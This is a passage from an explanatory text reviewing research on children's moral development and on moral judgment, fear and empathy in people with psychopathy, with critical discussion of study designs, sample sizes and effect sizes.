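Moral motivation scores at 18 predicted scores at 23 moderately well (*r* = 0.36). But children who scored higher at nine tended to score slightly lower at 18 (*r* = −0.21). Nunner-Winkler and Sodian suggest that the childhood scores, which were based only on predicted emotions, may have measured how quickly children's understanding of other people was developing. If so, children who stop describing victimisers as happy at an early age may understand other people sooner than most children do, without being unusually moral.

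Answers also depend on the situation. Heinrichs and colleagues gave 4,935 German-speaking pupils two stories, one about breaking an agreement to sell something and one about keeping someone else's money. In the ninth grade, 27% showed the happy victimiser pattern in one story and 12% in the other, but a pupil's answer to one did not predict the answer to the other. A general lack of moral motivation should have affected both. In another of their studies, between 31% and 49% of business students showed the pattern in stories about business decisions. The researchers did not ask the students whether they accepted the rules, so some may have been happy to break a rule because they saw nothing wrong with it.

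The emotions people expect after wrongdoing are nevertheless related to their behaviour. *When Being Bad Feels Good* describes a meta-analysis by Malti and Krettenauer of 42 studies with over 8,000 participants aged 4 to 20. Those who expected guilt or sadness after wrongdoing behaved less antisocially. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian call this relationship moderate and the relationship between expected emotions and helpful behaviour small. Both relationships were about as strong in young children as in adolescents, and participants' answers about their own emotions predicted antisocial behaviour better than their answers about other people's. In the LOGIC study, by contrast, only the answers participants gave in adolescence and adulthood predicted antisocial behaviour at 23.

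These correlations could mean that expecting guilt deters people from wrongdoing, or that children who often take things have learned that it can feel good.

### Fair shares and stickers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by observing what children do when obeying a rule means giving something up. Smith, Blake and Harris did this in *I Should but I Won't* (2013) with children aged three to eight at the Boston Museum of Science. Each child received four scented stickers in a favourite colour. One group of 58 children could put any number of their stickers in an envelope for a child who would visit later. They then said how many stickers another child should have given them.

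A second group of 44 children said how many stickers they themselves should share, and guessed how many another child had shared with them. In a follow-up study, another 59 children predicted how many they would share if they had the chance. The table gives the average number of stickers, where two is an equal split.

| | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What I should share | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
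| What another child should share | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| What another child did share (a guess) | 2.82 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| What I would share (a prediction) | 0.94 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| What children actually shared | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |

Children of all ages thought that everyone, including themselves, should share about equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds came close to doing so. The younger children expected others to share at least half, so they were not excusing their own behavior by assuming that others were selfish. In one group, the same children shared and also said how much another child should give. In that group, 70% of three- and four-year-olds gave less than the amount they said another child should give, compared with 58% of five- and six-year-olds and 24% of seven- and eight-year-olds.

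Smith and colleagues found little evidence that weak self-control explains why children fail to share. They used a game in which children had to say "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. Children who did well shared more, but only because they were older, and scores barely predicted sharing once the researchers took age into account. Scores on a second game, in which children had to obey a bear and ignore a dragon, were unrelated to sharing, but the game was so easy that the average score was 11 out of 12.

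The predictions are better evidence. A child whose willpower fails at the last moment should expect to share equally and then fall short. The younger children predicted that they would keep most of the stickers, so they seem to have had no intention of sharing equally. However, the predictions came from one group of children and the real sharing from another, which included only 11 three- and four-year-olds.

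Smith and colleagues conclude that children know the norm from an early age and gradually give it more weight against their own desires. They cite the explanations children gave after actually sharing. Among children whose explanations could be classified, 20% of three- and four-year-olds mentioned fairness or kindness, compared with 81% of seven- and eight-year-olds. This difference statistically accounted for the whole effect of age on sharing. But a child who has just kept every sticker is unlikely to say she wanted to be fair. The explanations may simply describe the choices, in which case they can't show what caused them.

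Older children might also care more about looking fair to the experimenter, who was watching. This can't be the whole explanation, because Blake and Rand found that sharing increased with age even when children chose in private.

The younger children are harder to place among the four levels. They said that they should share, and often that sharing was fair, which sounds like Carl. But adults constantly tell small children to share, so "I should" may mean only "grown-ups want me to", as it would for Ben. The younger children also had some motivation to share, since three- and four-year-olds gave away an average of half a sticker to a child they would never meet.

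### How a rule becomes the child's own

The psychologist Martin Hoffman had a theory of how children come to care about such rules. Suppose a boy pushes his sister over. His father can smack him, threaten him, or say, "Look, she's crying because you pushed her." Hoffman called the last response induction. The boy already feels some distress when someone cries, and his father's explanation connects that distress with his own act, which turns it into guilt. After many such episodes, just thinking about pushing someone can make him uneasy, even if his father is out of the room.

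Smacking and threats instead make the boy think about what will happen to him. Hoffman accepted that a parent may need to apply some pressure to get a child's attention, but thought too much would leave the child too frightened or angry to listen. His theory depends on affective empathy. A boy who felt nothing when his sister cried could understand the explanation perfectly, but he would feel no distress for it to build on.

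Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that a child internalises a parent's message in two steps, first perceiving it accurately and then accepting it. A girl whose mother shouts at her for breaking a neighbour's vase may conclude only that she should stay out of the neighbour's house. Her brother may understand that he should be careful with other people's things, but reject the message because he thinks the punishment unfair. Children are more likely to accept a message if the parent's reaction seems appropriate, if they want to please the parent, and if they feel they reached the conclusion themselves. Shouting may help a child perceive the message, by showing that the matter is important, but also make the child less likely to accept it.

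Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist, found ways to observe internalisation directly. In her laboratory, mothers asked their toddlers to tidy up or to leave some attractive toys alone. Some children obeyed eagerly and without reminders, which she called committed compliance. Others obeyed only while their mothers kept prompting them, which she called situational compliance. The researchers later left the children alone with the forbidden toys. Committed compliance predicted which children would obey the rule unsupervised, but situational compliance did not. Two toddlers who behave equally well in front of their mothers may therefore differ in how far they have internalised the rule.

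A child who obeys when alone may still be afraid that her mother will come back, so researchers also look for other signs that she has internalised the rules. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* lists four aspects of internalisation: regulating one's own behaviour, being troubled by other people's transgressions, confessing, and making amends. Confession is especially informative, because a child who only feared punishment would do better to keep quiet.

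### Fearful and fearless children

Kochanska proposed in the 1990s that children with different temperaments develop a conscience in different ways. A fearful child easily feels uncomfortable after doing something wrong. Gentle discipline, with little force or threat, is enough to make her notice that feeling and learn from it, and harsh discipline would overwhelm her. A fearless child feels too little discomfort for gentle discipline to work, and harsher punishment tends to make him angry. But he may still want to cooperate if he has a warm, responsive relationship with his mother.

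Her long-term studies supported this proposal. Gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in fearful toddlers, and a secure relationship with the mother predicted one in fearless toddlers. The second route resembles the model by Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, in which a learner adopts the values of people she is attached to.

Each study included about a hundred families, a small sample for showing that parenting affects two groups differently. Suppose warmth and conscience correlated at 0.35 among 50 fearless children and at zero among 50 fearful ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fearless children would be 0.08 to 0.57, and the difference between the groups would not be statistically significant. So a correlation in one group and none in the other is not enough to show that temperament matters.

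*Psychopathic Traits in Childhood* describes theories in which a fearless temperament leads to psychopathic traits by interfering with the development of conscience. If Kochanska is right, a warm relationship might prevent this in some children. *Annual Research Review* reports a later study by Kochanska, Kim, Boldt and Yoon that found something similar for callous-unemotional traits. Among young children with high levels of these traits, a more responsive relationship with the mother, and more shared enjoyment with the father, predicted fewer conduct problems later. There was no such association among children with low levels. This is encouraging, but it is not a direct replication, because fearlessness is different from callousness and a child's behavior can improve without the child developing a conscience.

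### What parenting studies cannot show

A correlation between gentle discipline and a strong conscience may arise because children influence their parents. A father will find it much easier to reason with a daughter who looks stricken when she hurts someone than with a son who laughs. Parents also pass on genes, so a calm, sympathetic mother may explain things patiently and have sympathetic children even if her explanations make no difference.

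Following families over time only partly separates the effect of a mother's discipline from the effect of her child's temperament. If researchers measure discipline when the child is two and conscience at five, the mother has already had two years to react to the child's temperament before the first measurement. Researchers can adjust for the temperament they measured at two, but not for aspects of it that their measures missed.

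*Temperament Characteristics of Children in Residential Care* reports correlations that shared genes are unlikely to explain, because the children were looked after by paid care workers. Workers who used more explanation had more fearful children in their care, and those who were more rigid had children who took more pleasure in intense experiences. The workers may have found that timid children responded to explanations and thrill-seekers ignored them, or the styles of discipline may have changed the children. The correlations would be the same either way. Adoption studies can rule out the effect of genes that parents and children share, but ruling out the children's influence on adults as well requires an experiment in which some adults change how they treat children and others carry on as before.

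## Tests of moral judgment in people with psychopathy

By the age of seven or eight, most children share roughly as much as they think they should. Researchers have studied adults with psychopathy in search of people who learned such norms but never came to care about them. Hervey Cleckley compared one of his psychopathic patients to a colour-blind man. According to Sackris in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Cleckley thought this patient could repeat the right words about good and evil, and glibly say he understood them, without realising that he didn't.

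A colour-blind driver can stop at every red light by knowing that the red lamp is at the top. Someone who feels nothing about right and wrong might similarly learn which acts other people condemn. Investigators therefore need a test that nobody could pass just by knowing what others condemn.

### Sorting moral wrongs from conventional ones

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of Turiel's interview to adult patients in secure British hospitals. In Turiel's interview, most four-year-olds say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that the patients were in the legal category of Psychopathic Disorder. This category was broader than the PCL-R diagnosis of psychopathy, so Blair could compare ten patients who scored as psychopaths with ten who did not.

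Blair believed that children learn the distinction through their reactions to other people's distress. He therefore expected the psychopathic patients to say that hitting, like wearing pyjamas to school, would be fine if the authorities allowed it. The patients did fail to separate the two kinds of act, but they did so by saying that both would be wrong even if the authorities allowed them. They were also less likely than the other patients to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

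Blair suggested that the patients hoped to be released and wanted to show that they had learned the rules. If so, a patient who could draw the distinction might still have condemned everything to be safe. The neglect of victims is harder to explain this way, because a patient who wanted to impress the staff should have mentioned them.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, add that Blair used stories written for children. They also note that adolescents with psychopathic tendencies made the opposite mistake from adults, calling most acts permissible. It is unclear why a lack of feeling should make adolescents too lenient and adults too strict.

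In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 imprisoned offenders to sort acts into moral and conventional wrongs. They told the offenders that half the acts were moral wrongs, which removed the incentive to put every act in that category, because half of those answers would be mistaken. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the offenders sorted the acts, but IQ and some facets of psychopathy did.

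A study of 109 people would detect a true correlation of 0.3 about nine times in ten, but one of 0.15 only about one time in three. So psychopathy probably doesn't prevent people from drawing the distinction, though it could make them slightly worse at it. However, prisoners could do well just by working out which acts other people consider morally wrong. Ben, who treats the norm about found wallets as other people's rule, could have answered every question correctly.

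In a study that Sackris describes, Fede and colleagues (2016) showed participants words for acts, such as stealing, charity and euthanasia, and asked whether they themselves thought each act was wrong. Participants with a diagnosis of psychopathy were more likely to answer "not wrong" about the acts the researchers counted as wrong. These participants may have known what others think of stealing and disagreed.

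### Dilemmas and the origin of the slogan

People can memorise that stealing is wrong, but trolley cases have no agreed answer, so people must apply whatever principles or feelings they have. Cima and colleagues gave 21 such dilemmas to three groups of Dutch men: 14 psychopathic offenders (with a PCL-R threshold of 26) and 23 other offenders, all from a forensic psychiatric centre, and 35 healthy men from the general population. Fourteen of the dilemmas were "personal", like pushing a man off a footbridge, and seven were "impersonal", like diverting a trolley with a switch. After each dilemma, the men said whether they would take the action described.

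All three groups said yes more often to impersonal harms than to personal ones, and their answers did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.81). Yet the psychopathic men seemed to have weaker emotional reactions. When the researchers gave all the men a stressful task, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopathic one. Cima and colleagues concluded that people can judge dilemmas normally without normal emotions. The paper's title, "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care", summarizes their view.

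Fourteen men is a small sample for such a conclusion. With groups of 14 and 23, a study has only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The psychopathic men said yes more often than the other groups in eight of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others. In four of those eight, the difference was between 20 and 40 percentage points.

The group's level of psychopathy is also uncertain. Cima and colleagues report an average PCL-R score of 27.08 with a standard deviation of 8.61. Fourteen scores with that average could not vary so much if all were at least 26, so either the figures contain an error or some of the men scored below that threshold.

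The men also said what they would do, which may differ from what they thought was right. In a study of French students, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues concluded that psychopathic traits affect people's choices in dilemmas but not their judgments. If they are right, Cima and colleagues asked the question more likely to reveal a difference, which makes it more impressive that they found none. But because the men were asked about their choices, the dilemmas did not directly test whether they knew right from wrong.

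A short questionnaire asked more directly about morality, including how important it is to keep a promise to a friend and not to steal. The three groups had similar scores. Cima and colleagues included the questionnaire to check whether the psychopathic men were lying about the dilemmas, but a man who wanted to look good would be unlikely to say that stealing was fine.

The study gives even less support to the other half of the slogan, "don't care", because it didn't measure whether the men cared about their judgments. The psychopathic men's crimes don't show whether they cared either, since the other offenders had committed similar ones. Among the psychopathic men, 29% had committed murder, compared with 35% of the other offenders.

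### Judging accidents

In *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) used stories in which feeling for the victim should make more difference. In one, Grace puts white powder from a container labelled "sugar" into her friend's coffee. The powder is poisonous, and her friend dies. Grace meant no harm, but people tend to judge such acts as somewhat wrong, apparently because the outcome is so bad. Someone who felt little about the friend's death should find it easier to excuse Grace.

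The researchers compared 20 prisoners in Wisconsin who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with 25 who scored 20 or less. Each man read 48 stories and rated the act in each from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable). The stories varied in whether the person meant to cause harm and whether harm resulted. In the attempted-harm version of Grace's story, for example, she believes the powder is poison, but it is sugar. The table gives the average ratings.

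| Type of act | Psychopathic prisoners | Other prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm that happens | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Attempted harm that fails | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Accidental harm | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| No harm meant or done | 6.17 | 6.02 |

As the researchers had predicted, the groups differed only in how they judged accidents. The psychopathic prisoners were more lenient in 37 of the 48 stories. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 1.6 points, and 19 prisoners with intermediate psychopathy scores judged accidents much as the low scorers did. All the prisoners were white. Young and colleagues left out Black prisoners because several earlier findings about the thinking and emotions of psychopathic prisoners had failed to replicate among Black prisoners, so it is doubtful how widely the new finding applies.

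Calling this leniency a moral deficit would also be odd, because Grace had no reason to doubt the label, and many people would say on reflection that she did nothing wrong. Barrett and his colleagues found that healthy people in different societies vary greatly in how far they excuse accidents. Judgments of deliberate harm are more relevant to whether someone knows right from wrong, and the two groups of prisoners rated deliberate harm almost identically. However, both averages were close to the bottom of the scale, so a small difference could easily have been missed.

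### Combining the studies

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas like the trolley cases, and others used interviews and questionnaires based on Kohlberg's theory. In the best-known of Kohlberg's dilemmas, a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Whether or not they approve of the theft, people score low if they appeal to self-interest, such as the risk of prison, and high if they appeal to the value of human life or the importance of laws that everyone can rely on.

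In this analysis, a positive correlation means that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in dilemmas, or gave less advanced reasons on Kohlberg's tests of moral reasoning. The average correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning, though the second was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11).

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. That share is 2.6% for dilemmas and 1% for moral reasoning. If both measures follow bell curves, the correlation of 0.16 for dilemmas means that about 55% of people with above-average psychopathy scores give more unusual answers than average, compared with 45% of people with below-average scores. Nobody could reliably identify psychopaths from their answers to trolley problems.

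The true correlations might be smaller still. The average was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, although this difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06). But unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are. If the measures of psychopathy and of moral judgment each had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.23 would appear as 0.16.

Results from individual samples also varied widely around the averages, from −0.41 to 0.67. For example, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic prisoners were more willing than others to accept impersonal harms, and that those with little anxiety were also more willing to accept personal ones. Of the dilemma studies in the analysis, only theirs and the one by Cima and colleagues used the PCL-R, and Marshall and colleagues count just 80 participants across the two. The figure of 0.16 therefore comes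 mostly from students and members of the public who filled in questionnaires about themselves.

In a separate analysis of 4,294 people, Marshall and colleagues examined which considerations people regard as relevant to right and wrong. Those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (*r* = −0.26), fairness (−0.17), purity (−0.15) and authority (−0.14). Because people report what matters to them, this kind of questionnaire comes closer to measuring whether they endorse moral norms. The correlations are modest, but they fit the idea that psychopathy has more to do with endorsing norms than with knowing them.

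### Separating norms from consequences

Ordinary dilemmas may also hide part of the effect, because the same answer can have different causes. Someone who would push the man off the footbridge may care a great deal about saving five people or very little about killing one, and someone who wouldn't push him may respect the norm against killing or simply prefer to do nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews research that uses the CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model to separate these influences.

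Each dilemma in this research has four versions. In one dilemma, a hospital director can stop a virus from spreading by giving a student a drug that will kill her. In the first version, the virus is deadly to children and old people, so giving her the drug would do more good than harm. In the second, the virus causes only stomach cramps. A norm against killing forbids the act in both.

In the third and fourth versions, the student will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, but sending her home might spread the virus. A norm of saving lives now requires the director to act. The benefits of acting outweigh the harms if the virus causes only cramps, but not if it is deadly to children and old people.

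The model has three parameters, which apply in a fixed order. *C* is the probability that consequences settle the answer, in which case the person acts if the benefits are greater than the costs and otherwise does nothing. If consequences don't settle it, *N* is the probability that the norm does. If neither does, *I* is the probability that the person does nothing. The probabilities of acting are therefore:

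forbidden, benefits greater: *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

forbidden, costs greater: (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

required, benefits greater: *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

required, costs greater: (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

Suppose Eva has a *C* of 0.2, an *N* of 0.5 and an *I* of 0.6. Frank is less sensitive to consequences and norms and has no preference for inaction, so his values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The table shows how often each would act.

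| Version | Eva | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, benefits greater | 36% | 46% |
| Forbidden, costs greater | 16% | 36% |
| Required, benefits greater | 76% | 64% |
| Required, costs greater | 56% | 54% |

In the footbridge case, as in the first version, a norm forbids an act that would save more lives than it would end. Frank is more willing than Eva to act in the first version, and he seems more concerned about saving lives. But when the act would do more harm than good, the chance that he acts drops by only 10 percentage points, compared with 20 for Eva. He acts more often in the first version because the norm against killing influences him less and he has no preference for doing nothing.

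People with many psychopathic traits seem to resemble Frank. Gawronski and Ng pooled the available studies and found that higher psychopathy scores went with lower sensitivity to norms (*r* = −0.454), slightly lower sensitivity to consequences (−0.147) and a slightly weaker preference for inaction (−0.163). The correlation with sensitivity to norms corresponds to about 21% of the variation, far more than the 2.6% for ordinary dilemmas. In a case like the footbridge, a person is more likely to act if they disregard norms but less likely to if they disregard consequences, so the two tendencies partly cancel out.

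Luke, Neumann and Gawronski measured the four facets of psychopathy separately in 443 people (*Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*). The affective and interpersonal facets, which include callousness and manipulation, accounted for most of the difference in sensitivity to norms. Gawronski and Ng report that people with more empathic concern are more sensitive to norms, but not reliably more so to consequences. Both findings fit the idea that people respect norms against harm partly because they feel for the victim.

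The model describes patterns in people's answers and does not imply that they consider consequences before norms. The order in which it places the two still affects the figures, because *N* covers only the answers that consequences did not determine. The method also requires participants to interpret the stories as the researchers intended. For example, someone who thinks the student might survive the drug could give it to her without disregarding any norm against killing.

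People in general are less sensitive to norms when they say what they would do than when they say what is acceptable (*r* = −0.150), so a gap between judgment and choice is not unique to psychopathy.

### Personal standards and society's standards

Someone who disregards a norm in these dilemmas may not know that other people hold it, or may know but reject it. Luke and Gawronski tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments* with 337 American online workers. They asked some participants whether they personally found each act acceptable, and others whether society would. If people with many psychopathic traits know society's standards but don't share them, psychopathy scores should be related only to answers about participants' own standards. If they misunderstand society's standards, the scores should be equally related to both kinds of answer.

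According to Gawronski and Ng, people with higher psychopathy scores had a different view than people with lower scores of how much weight society gives to consequences. They had a similar view of society's attitude to inaction, but personally objected less to acting. On norms against harm, they differed both in their own standards and in what they thought society's standards were.

In this experiment, people who scored higher on psychopathy seemed somewhat worse than others at reporting and applying society's norms, and they were also less inclined to endorse them. Their grasp of norms was weaker on at least two of the four levels. If they simply knew right from wrong and didn't care, they should have lacked only the motivation and described society's standards as accurately as anyone else.

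Some of these differences may have causes other than misunderstanding. People often assume that others share their views, so a woman who sees nothing wrong with giving the student the drug may guess that society agrees with her. Also, nobody knows exactly what society thinks about such an unusual case.

Inattention could have a similar effect. Participants who click at random will appear insensitive to both norms and consequences. They will also tend to get middling psychopathy scores, which are above average because most people score low. If 5% of participants did this, and they scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than everyone else on psychopathy and 1.5 lower on sensitivity, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.10. This could explain much of the correlation between psychopathy and sensitivity to consequences, but it is much too small to explain the correlation with sensitivity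 to norms.

### Whom the tests describe

The CNI studies of psychopathy that Gawronski and Ng reviewed used students and online volunteers. Many of the high scorers in these samples would probably fall well short of 30 on the PCL-R. Their answers show how judgments vary with ordinary differences in callousness, and the pattern might not continue among people with severe psychopathy. But volunteers have little reason to fake, because their answers won't affect whether anyone releases or detains them. The participants in studies of offenders clearly qualify for the diagnosis, but they may have a lot to gain from giving the right answer.

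Self-report scales are also partly circular. One item on the Levenson scale is "For me, what's right is whatever I can get away with." Agreeing with this is already an unusual moral judgment, so people who agree with such statements will probably differ from others on at least one test of moral judgment.

The PCL-R creates a similar problem, because raters score lack of remorse, callousness and failure to accept responsibility. If two prisoners committed the same robbery and one convinces the rater that he is horrified by what he did, he will receive a lower score and may end up in the comparison group, even if he is lying. A later finding that the psychopathic group shows less remorse would then partly reflect how the rater sorted the men. This circularity affects claims about caring more than claims about knowing, since no item on the checklist measures whether a person can tell a moral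 wrong, such as hitting, from a breach of convention, such as wearing pyjamas.

Philosophers have often written as if the evidence were much clearer than it is. Sackris lists several who treat Blair's 1995 study as showing that psychopaths can't make moral judgments, including Prinz and Nichols, who would welcome that result because their theories give feelings a central place in morality. Jalava and Griffiths, in *Philosophers On Psychopaths* (2017), argue that philosophers have misread the data and that careful analysis does not support the severe impairments they describe. This criticism seems fair, since Blair compared two groups of ten, and Aharoni and his colleagues failed to find the same deficit in 109 offenders. It also applies to anyone who cites only Cima and colleagues as proof that psychopaths' moral knowledge is intact.

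Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths went further in a 2020 systematic review, finding no consistent, well-replicated evidence that people with psychopathy have impaired moral judgment. Luke, Neumann and Gawronski reply that the review considered only traditional dilemmas, which can conceal insensitivity to norms. They are right about dilemmas, but their own evidence comes from online volunteers, while the review concerned people whom clinicians diagnose using Hare's checklists, so both sides could be right about the people they studied.

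In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen extends the criticism to the diagnosis itself, arguing that research has not supported what courts and prisons assume about people who receive it. These assumptions can have serious consequences. In a 2009 death-penalty case, the defence called the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl to testify about the psychopathy of the defendant, Brian Dugan, which it presented as a reason to consider him less responsible.

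Sackris offers a more theoretical reason for doubt. He argues that people use the same general capacity for moral and non-moral judgments, so a disorder could hardly disable moral judgment alone. But a general capacity can fail on one subject for lack of the right information. A deaf person, for example, may reason well but be unable to tell whether a violin is out of tune. Similarly, if people normally rely on feelings to judge harm, someone without those feelings could have trouble with moral questions in particular, even if no part of the brain is devoted to morality.

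The diagnosis may also combine people who differ in important ways. Marshall and colleagues describe an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders. Those who scored high on the affective facet of the PCL-R appealed to advanced moral reasons more often than others, while those who scored high on the interpersonal, lifestyle and antisocial facets did so less often. The sample is far too small to establish that callous offenders reason better about morality, but opposite tendencies like these could cancel out in a total score. Most studies of offenders in the meta-analysis did not report the facets separately.

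## Laboratory studies of feeling and learning in psychopathy

People with psychopathy can usually tell which acts others consider wrong, although they seem to give some norms less weight. Psychologists have proposed three main explanations for why this knowledge affects their conduct so little.

Suppose a boy snatches a toy from his sister. She cries, and their father shouts at him. Most children find both the crying and the shouting unpleasant, and become less inclined to snatch.

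In James Blair's account, children develop an aversion to snatching mainly because it makes other children cry. Other people's distress acts as a punishment, so after enough episodes the thought of snatching makes a child uneasy. A boy who hardly minds his sister's crying never acquires this aversion, though he may still learn that snatching is forbidden. If Blair is right, people with psychopathy should respond weakly to other people's fear and sadness.

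According to David Lykken's low-fear account, a boy who feels little fear learns little from punishment such as shouting, because the prospect of more doesn't worry him. The account predicts that people with psychopathy will show weak bodily signs of fear when something unpleasant is coming, and will be slow to learn how to avoid it.

Joseph Newman proposed that the problem is attention. The boy would mind the crying and the shouting if he took them in, but he is concentrating on the toy. If Newman is right, people with psychopathy should respond normally to a threat, or to someone's distress, whenever they are attending to it.

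### Learning from punishment

Lykken tested his idea in 1957 with a machine that worked like a maze. At each of 20 points, the player pressed one of four levers, trying to learn the sequence of correct ones. One of the three wrong levers gave an electric shock, so a player who ignored the shocks would get one on about a third of his errors. Lykken compared offenders who fitted Cleckley's description of psychopathy with other offenders and with non-offenders, in groups of no more than about 20. All three groups learned the sequence about equally well, but the psychopathic group was the worst at avoiding the shocks.

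Blair's account doesn't obviously explain this, since nobody else was in distress. Newman's account explains it as well as Lykken's does, because players concentrating on the route might have paid little attention to the shocks. People with psychopathy can also learn from some punishments. When Frank Schmauk used a similar task in 1970, psychopathic offenders were poor at avoiding shocks but learned to avoid losing money about as well as other people did.

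In 1986, Newman and David Kosson tested the low-fear account against the attention account by studying passive avoidance, which means learning to hold back a response that brings punishment. Offenders saw numbers on a screen and had to learn by trial and error which ones to respond to. In one version, they won money for responding to the right numbers and lost money for responding to the wrong ones. Psychopathic offenders responded to the wrong numbers more often than other offenders did. In the other version, offenders could only lose money, either by responding to a wrong number or by failing to respond to a right one, and the two groups did about equally well. If psychopathic offenders simply learned little from punishment, they should have done worse in both versions, but they did worse only when they could also win money.

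In a later experiment, Newman and his colleagues (2010) directly varied what prisoners paid attention to. The prisoners saw coloured letters, and one colour meant that an electric shock might follow. The researchers measured how hard the prisoners blinked at sudden bursts of noise, since people blink harder when they are afraid. When the task was to report the colour, psychopathic prisoners showed as much fear as the others. They showed less when they had to report something else about the letters. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that psychopaths simply lack fear.

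Other results favour Lykken or Blair. In a 2004 passive-avoidance study by Blair and his colleagues, the size of the rewards affected how well people with psychopathy learned, but the size of the punishments did not. Newman's account doesn't clearly predict that difference.

*Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of bodily responses to threat in male offenders and analysed the PCL-R's two broad factors separately. Factor 1 consists of the interpersonal and affective facets, and Factor 2 of the lifestyle and antisocial ones.

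| PCL-R score | Studies | Participants | Correlation with threat response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 12 | 1,112 | −0.22 |
| Factor 2 | 9 | 801 | −0.005 |

The correlation between response to threat and the total psychopathy score was only −0.05, so a researcher who grouped prisoners by total score could easily miss the weak response that goes with callousness and manipulation (Factor 1). The correlation with Factor 1 is stronger but still modest. If both measures follow bell curves, about 57% of men with above-average Factor 1 scores have a below-average response to threat, compared with 43% of the other men. Weak fear may contribute to psychopathy, but many callous offenders respond to threats at least as strongly as the average offender.

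### Knowing what others feel and caring about it

Callous children and autistic children can both seem indifferent when someone is upset. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) tested whether the reasons differ. They studied 96 boys aged 9 to 16: 21 with psychopathic tendencies (serious conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits), 23 with conduct problems but lower callousness, 21 with autism, and 31 comparison boys from mainstream schools.

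The researchers asked the boys to imagine being aggressive towards another boy and to rate how much they would care about various results. When the aggression was a way of getting something, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than comparison boys about making the victim feel bad, and more about being the boss. When it was retaliation, they said they would care less about being punished. These results give some support to both Blair's account and Lykken's. Autistic boys said they would care about victims as much as comparison boys did.

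The boys also rated how much fear or guilt they would feel in situations such as having made fun of a quiet girl until she cried. Two further tasks measured theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, intend or feel. In one, the boys said where characters in a story mistakenly thought some chocolate was. In the other, they described short animations in which two triangles seemed to do things like trick each other. The table gives the average scores.

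| | Psychopathic tendencies | Conduct problems | Autism | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own fear (out of 4) | 2.28 | 2.54 | 3.09 | 2.90 |
| Own guilt (out of 4) | 2.89 | 3.27 | 3.43 | 3.35 |
| Chocolate story (out of 14) | 14.00 | 13.65 | 13.20 | 13.93 |
| Triangles (out of 20) | 12.26 | 13.16 | 11.19 | 13.75 |

Boys with psychopathic tendencies expected significantly less fear than comparison boys. The differences in guilt were not quite significant (*p* = 0.08), but Jones and colleagues note that boys asked directly about guilt may give the answer that makes them look good. Autistic boys did worse than comparison boys on both theory-of-mind tasks, but boys with psychopathic tendencies did not differ significantly from comparison boys on either. Jones and colleagues conclude that autistic boys have trouble knowing what others think, while boys with psychopathic tendencies know what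 others think but don't care.

The evidence for "don't care" is stronger than the evidence for "know". Every boy with psychopathic tendencies got full marks on the chocolate story, so it was too easy to reveal a mild difficulty. On the triangles, they scored about 0.6 of a standard deviation below the comparison boys, and their scores were closer to those of the autistic boys. With groups this small, a real difference of that size can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

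A much larger body of evidence suggests there is such a difference. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did worse on these tasks. This held for children and adults, and for tasks about thoughts and tasks about feelings. The impairment was greater for interpersonal and affective traits than for lifestyle and antisocial ones. This fits poorly with the popular picture of the psychopath as a manipulator who reads people unusually well.

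However, a low score can reflect lack of effort as well as lack of ability. A con artist may read a victim closely when he wants her savings but make no effort to interpret two triangles in a laboratory task. Researchers have to give people with psychopathy a reason to try in order to find out whether they can't respond to other people's feelings or just don't bother to.

### Telling offenders to empathise

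Meffert and colleagues (2013) studied 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men. In a brain scanner, the men watched films of two hands interacting, some of which showed one hand hurting the other. At first they just watched. Later, the researchers told them to empathize with the people in the films. The men also received similar touches on their own hands so that the researchers could identify which brain regions responded to real touch.

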